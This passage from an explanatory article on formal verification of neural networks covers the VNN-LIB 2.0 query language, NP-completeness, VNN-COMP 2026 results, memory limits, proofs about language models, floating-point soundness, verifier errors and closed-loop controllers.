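(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The query is satisfied by any two inputs, X and U, where X is no larger than U but gives a larger output. If the verifier proves that no such pair exists, the output never falls as the input rises. In the old version, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file, so they verified a different file from the one they ran. The word `real` lets the verifier ignore rounding. A user who wants a proof about the rounded arithmetic writes `float32` or another computer number type instead.

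Verifier developers and benchmark designers adopted VNN-LIB 2.0 quickly. Every benchmark in the main part of the 2026 competition was available in the new format, and the verifiers could read most of them. But the exact meaning of a query still depends on the meaning of the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal definition. Roy and colleagues deal with this by listing what such a definition would have to provide. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX but has not announced a release date.

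The new language also still describes a property one number at a time. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which a user can define "robust" once and apply it to a whole set of labelled pictures. These languages make it easier to write properties that people can already state in mathematics, but they don't provide a definition of, for example, a pedestrian.

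### What people can state today

People can state a property exactly if it concerns measured quantities, compares a network's answers on related inputs, or refers to right answers available from another source, such as a table or an equation. They can't state exactly what it means for a network to recognise pedestrians in real photographs, or for a chatbot's advice to do no harm.

Developers who can't write a specification for a network can sometimes write one for the system that contains it. A bank can't define harmless advice, but it can require that its chatbot never move money without the customer's approval, and ordinary software can enforce that rule.

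An emergency braking system is harder to verify. It must keep the car a safe distance from anyone in its path. Engineers can state this requirement without mentioning pixels, because a model of the road can represent a person as an object with a position. To prove that the whole system meets the requirement, they would also need a model of how people look to the camera, in any clothes and any weather. Without that model, they can still prove properties of the rest of the system, for example that the car stops in time if the network detects a person at least 40 metres away. They then have to measure how often the network detects people that early.

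## How far proofs reach: network size and the running system

Even when people can state a property precisely, they may be unable to prove it because the network is too large or too irregular for any verifier. A finished proof usually applies only to the network's formula in exact arithmetic, while a car or a phone runs it in rounded arithmetic on particular hardware.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

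Katz and colleagues, who verified the collision-avoidance networks, also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. According to the theorem, every other problem with easily checked answers, such as whether a delivery route shorter than 100 kilometres exists, can be translated into a question about a ReLU network. A method that quickly answered every such question about ReLU networks would therefore solve all those problems quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

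Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that the proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find values that make every clause true.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" is false only if a and b are 0 and c is 1, and one ReLU can detect that:

```
max(0, c − a − b)
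```

This neuron gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can have one such neuron for each clause and add up their outputs. If the total is 0, every clause is true.

However, a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Setting every variable to one half makes every clause neuron zero, even if the puzzle has no solution. Two more neurons for each variable x prevent this:

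```
max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)
```

This expression is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive when x is between them. The verifier then has to decide whether any input makes both totals zero. If it proves that none does, the puzzle has no solution.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. As far as anyone knows, every exact method is slow on some networks, but these may not be the ones people want to verify. Verifiers can handle even some networks built from logic puzzles. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition encodes 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables, using as many neurons per clause and variable as the construction above. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations of values, yet four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles, with about 100 seconds for each.

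### The 2026 competition

The best evidence about actual networks comes from this annual competition, VNN-COMP. Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 edition, which Ladner and colleagues describe. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, and each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The average time limit for a benchmark ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes. The organisers ran every verifier on rented computers of equal cost.

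A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored zero for no answer. Under these rules, answering raises a verifier's expected score only if the answer is more than 94% likely to be right. The organisers then rescaled each benchmark so that the best verifier got 100 points.

The program α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It decided 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 problems with no recorded mistakes. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also helps organise the competition, had the AI tool Claude Code write it, which took two months.

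Another organiser entered a basic verifier, SuperSimple, to show how much the advanced methods add. It searches for a counterexample by gradient steps and then tries bound propagation, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. The advanced methods in a modern verifier therefore serve mainly to prove that no counterexample exists.

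Verifying the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours for the first property. In 2026, three verifiers decided all 186 problems about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

Nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, the benchmark about recognising questions to a chatbot, and its networks have only about 4,000 weights. The overall figure of 94% is therefore not a success rate for networks in general.

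### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks:

| Task | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
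| VGG-16, a large image network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16 and left more than a third of the transformer problems undecided.

Part of the explanation is how much of the input may change. The VGG-16 properties allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The network's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The verifier can treat the others as constants. The effect of that pixel spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with a far smaller problem than the number of weights suggests.

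For the vision transformers, all 3,072 input values may change at once, each by up to 1/255. The benchmark's designers kept these networks to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. Attention multiplies quantities together and divides by a sum, and straight-line bounds are looser for these operations than for a ReLU. The designers also removed pictures for which a simple method gave a proof or a search found a counterexample, so the remaining 200 problems are harder than a random selection would be.

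Very small networks can also be hard to verify. The drone controller's network has 275 weights and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 problems, but no other verifier decided more than nine.

Another benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter to make networks harder to verify without changing their outputs. The program rewrites each network to have more unstable neurons, which a verifier may have to split into cases. The verifier Bright decided 96% of the collision-avoidance problems but only 68% of the Relusplitter problems, which include rewritten versions of some of the same networks.

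Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, usually at some cost in accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, who entered SuperSimple, trained networks on small colour photographs in this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures:

| Network and allowed change | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and proved robust | Out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
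| Standard width, 2/255 | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| Greater width, 2/255 | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57% | 35% | 1% |

The network in the second row is a wider version of the first. Widening the network raised accuracy by two percentage points and doubled the share of pictures that α,β-CROWN could not settle. The network trained for the larger change was much easier to settle, but mislabels over 40% of ordinary pictures.

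The proved regions often cover only tiny physical changes. In a benchmark about indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties, but these properties allow the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

### Running out of memory

Network size directly limits verification because the calculation has to fit in a graphics processor's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons. Its weights take up about 4 gigabytes, but calculating bounds for a batch of inputs took nearly 27 gigabytes because the verifier also stores the coefficients of its linear formulas.

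They tried two ways to share the work between two processors. Splitting the calculation itself halved the memory each processor needed, but made the bounds far too loose in deeper networks. The second way split only the stored weights, and the processors assembled each layer's full weights just before using them and deleted them afterward. This gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and cut peak memory by 34% to 39%.

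With branch and bound, however, the main bottleneck was storing the slopes for unstable neurons rather than the weights, because each case needs its own slopes. A single set of slopes for a million unstable neurons in 1,000 cases would contain a billion values and take up 4 gigabytes. Splitting the weights among more processors doesn't reduce the memory needed for the slopes.

### Proofs about language models

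Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^94 texts of 20 pieces. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try all of them.

They propose to translate the model into a *weighted automaton*, a simpler machine for which algorithms already exist to check many properties. It has a fixed number of states and a table of weights M for each symbol, and it computes its output by multiplying the tables in order:

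```
output for w1 w2 ... wn  =  start · M(w1) · M(w2) · ... · M(wn) · end
```

The automaton is built from a large table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. Each cell holds the model's output for that beginning and ending joined together. If every row is a combination of r basic rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the model exactly on texts up to the chosen length. If this is only approximately true, the theorem bounds the error.

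The theorem covers one-layer transformers. For an alphabet of two symbols and a length of up to 10, the table has 2,047 rows. For 50,000 word pieces and a length of up to 3, it has more than 10^14 rows. Filling in the table requires running the model on every text up to twice the chosen length, so anyone with enough computing power to do that could check those texts directly. Agarwal and colleagues call this exponential growth a fundamental bottleneck and haven't tried the method on a real-world transformer. They also describe a test of whether a language model's outputs match a given automaton, but it uses random samples, so it gives a level of confidence rather than a proof.

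Researchers have proved narrower statements about actual language models. Zhang and colleagues proved which words GPT-2's attention heads attend to when the numbers representing a given sentence change by tiny amounts. They needed a shortcut because exactly describing the possible values of one attention score would take about 590,000 terms. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much one layer's output can differ from that of its stand-in network. Neither result limits what the model writes. The developers of the verifier NeuralSAT are working on ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of internal values intended for large GPT models.

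The safeNLP benchmark makes the proof easier by leaving out the language model and covering only the small network that classifies its output. α,β-CROWN proved that this network classifies every point correctly in 418 of the 1,080 boxes of rephrased questions, and found a misclassified point in each of the other 662.

### Arithmetic that depends on order

Suppose a verifier has proved a property of a network's formula. The running network can still break it, because computers round. Double precision, a common number format, keeps 53 binary digits. It can store 2^53 but not 2^53 + 1, which it rounds down to 2^53 here. The order of a sum therefore matters:

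```
(2^53 + 1) − 2^53  =  0
(2^53 − 2^53) + 1  =  1
```

A neuron in a large network may add up thousands of products. Graphics processors divide such sums into parts, and the order they combine them in can depend on the chip and the software, or change from one run to the next. The same network can then give slightly different outputs for the same input.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its limits always contain the output of the formula in exact arithmetic. It is *practically sound* if they always contain the output the deployed network actually computes.

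They proved that interval arithmetic can have the first property without the second, and the sum above shows why. If the verifier starts with 2^53 − 2^53, it gets exactly 0, and adding 1 gives the range [1, 1]. That range is correct for exact arithmetic, but a computer that adds in the other order gets 0, which lies outside it. If the verifier uses that order too, it rounds outwards and gets [0, 2], which contains both results. Interval arithmetic is therefore practically sound if the deployed network always adds in one known order and the verifier follows it. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to achieve when the order can vary.

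In an honestly trained network, these differences are usually tiny and matter only for inputs very close to a boundary between two answers. But Szász and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately build a network that behaves very differently in a particular computing environment than it does in exact arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to such networks. Anyone who receives a network from an untrusted source therefore can't rely on a proof that ignores where the network will run.

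Verifiers also make rounding errors. LeCates and Wu (2026) write in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their program's guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold "modulo floating-point rounding". Some verifiers account for these errors. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers are also software, and software has bugs. Of the thirteen entrants in 2026, eight gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect. Their count combines wrong verdicts with claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid:

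| Verifier | Incorrect answers |
| --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT answered 963 safeNLP problems correctly, but 86 incorrect answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero.

The organisers can't catch every mistake, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. When verifiers disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a working counterexample, so a false proof goes unpenalised if nobody finds one. ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got full marks. Those proofs may be right, but ACT made mistakes on other benchmarks and came tenth overall. The vision-transformer benchmark's designers also warn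 that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the problems with known counterexamples.

Two other benchmarks test verifiers directly. The logic puzzles have known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers placed where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN gave its one incorrect answer on SoundnessBench.

Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's conditions by up to a small tolerance. A true property could therefore look false, and two verifiers could give opposite answers that both counted as correct.

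Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1. If the organisers get 1.00002, the counterexample is valid and any verifier that reported a proof loses points. If they get 0.99997, which is within 0.0001 of a violation, the verifier that found the input still gets full points, but the others aren't penalised. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the organisers' own run also rounds its results.

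### Checkable proofs and limits on rounding

One remedy for faulty verifiers is to make them write out their proofs. A counterexample is easy to check, but when a verifier reports that none exists, users normally have to trust it. A proof-producing verifier also lists the cases it considered and the inequalities that rule out a counterexample in each one. A small separate program can then check that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities do rule out counterexamples, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. Ladner and colleagues make such proofs a long-term goal for the competition. The proofs can be very long because branch and bound may create an enormous number of cases.

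A checked proof would still be about the formula in exact arithmetic. To connect it to the running network, people need a limit on the effect of rounding. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, derive such limits by treating the computed output as the exact output of a slightly different network. If one operation has a relative rounding error of at most u, the basic limits on the relative change after n operations are

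```
worst case:              n·u / (1 − n·u)
with high probability:   about λ·√n·u
```

where a larger λ gives a higher probability. With λ = 4, the second limit holds at least 99.9% of the time, provided that rounding errors average out to zero whatever the earlier errors were.

For n = 4,096 operations in single precision, where u is about 6 × 10^−8, the worst-case limit is 0.024% and the probable one is 0.0015%. Half precision saves memory and time, but it raises u to about 0.0005. n·u is then above 1, so the worst-case formula no longer gives any limit, and the probable limit is about 13%.

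In principle, a verifier could use the worst-case limit to cover the running network by proving the property for every network whose weights and inputs are within that distance of the original ones. The limit doesn't depend on the order of addition, so the proof wouldn't either. Such a check should also reject a network that is dangerously sensitive to the order. In the sum above, for instance, changing 2^53 by one part in 10^16 changes the result by about 1. The verifier NNV can already handle some changes to the weights, but covering every weight at once would make the bounds looser.

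Engineers can also avoid the problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, which works like whole-number arithmetic, so the order of addition doesn't matter as long as the total stays within range. Szász and colleagues mention it as a possible route to practical soundness. Converting a network to fixed point changes its weights, so engineers also have to bound the resulting error, which is the subject of *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026).

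### Controllers and the things they control

A network that steers a vehicle is only part of a running system, and its outputs affect its later inputs. Some proofs cover this loop. The cersyve benchmark, for example, combines a controller, a model of how the controlled system moves, and a set of states that are supposed to be safe. The verifier has to prove that every state in the set obeys the safety rules and leads to another state in the set. If so, a system that starts in the set stays safe at every later step. Loop invariants in conventional programs rely on the same reasoning.

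Three verifiers decided all 12 cersyve problems, proving six and refuting six. The networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights, and two to six numbers describe each state.

The drone benchmark is similar but adds another approximation. The equations for a drone's flight include sines and cosines, so the designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate them and verified the controller against that network. A proof that the controller keeps this simulated drone stable applies to a real drone only if the network predicts the real drone's flight closely enough, and checking that requires measurements.
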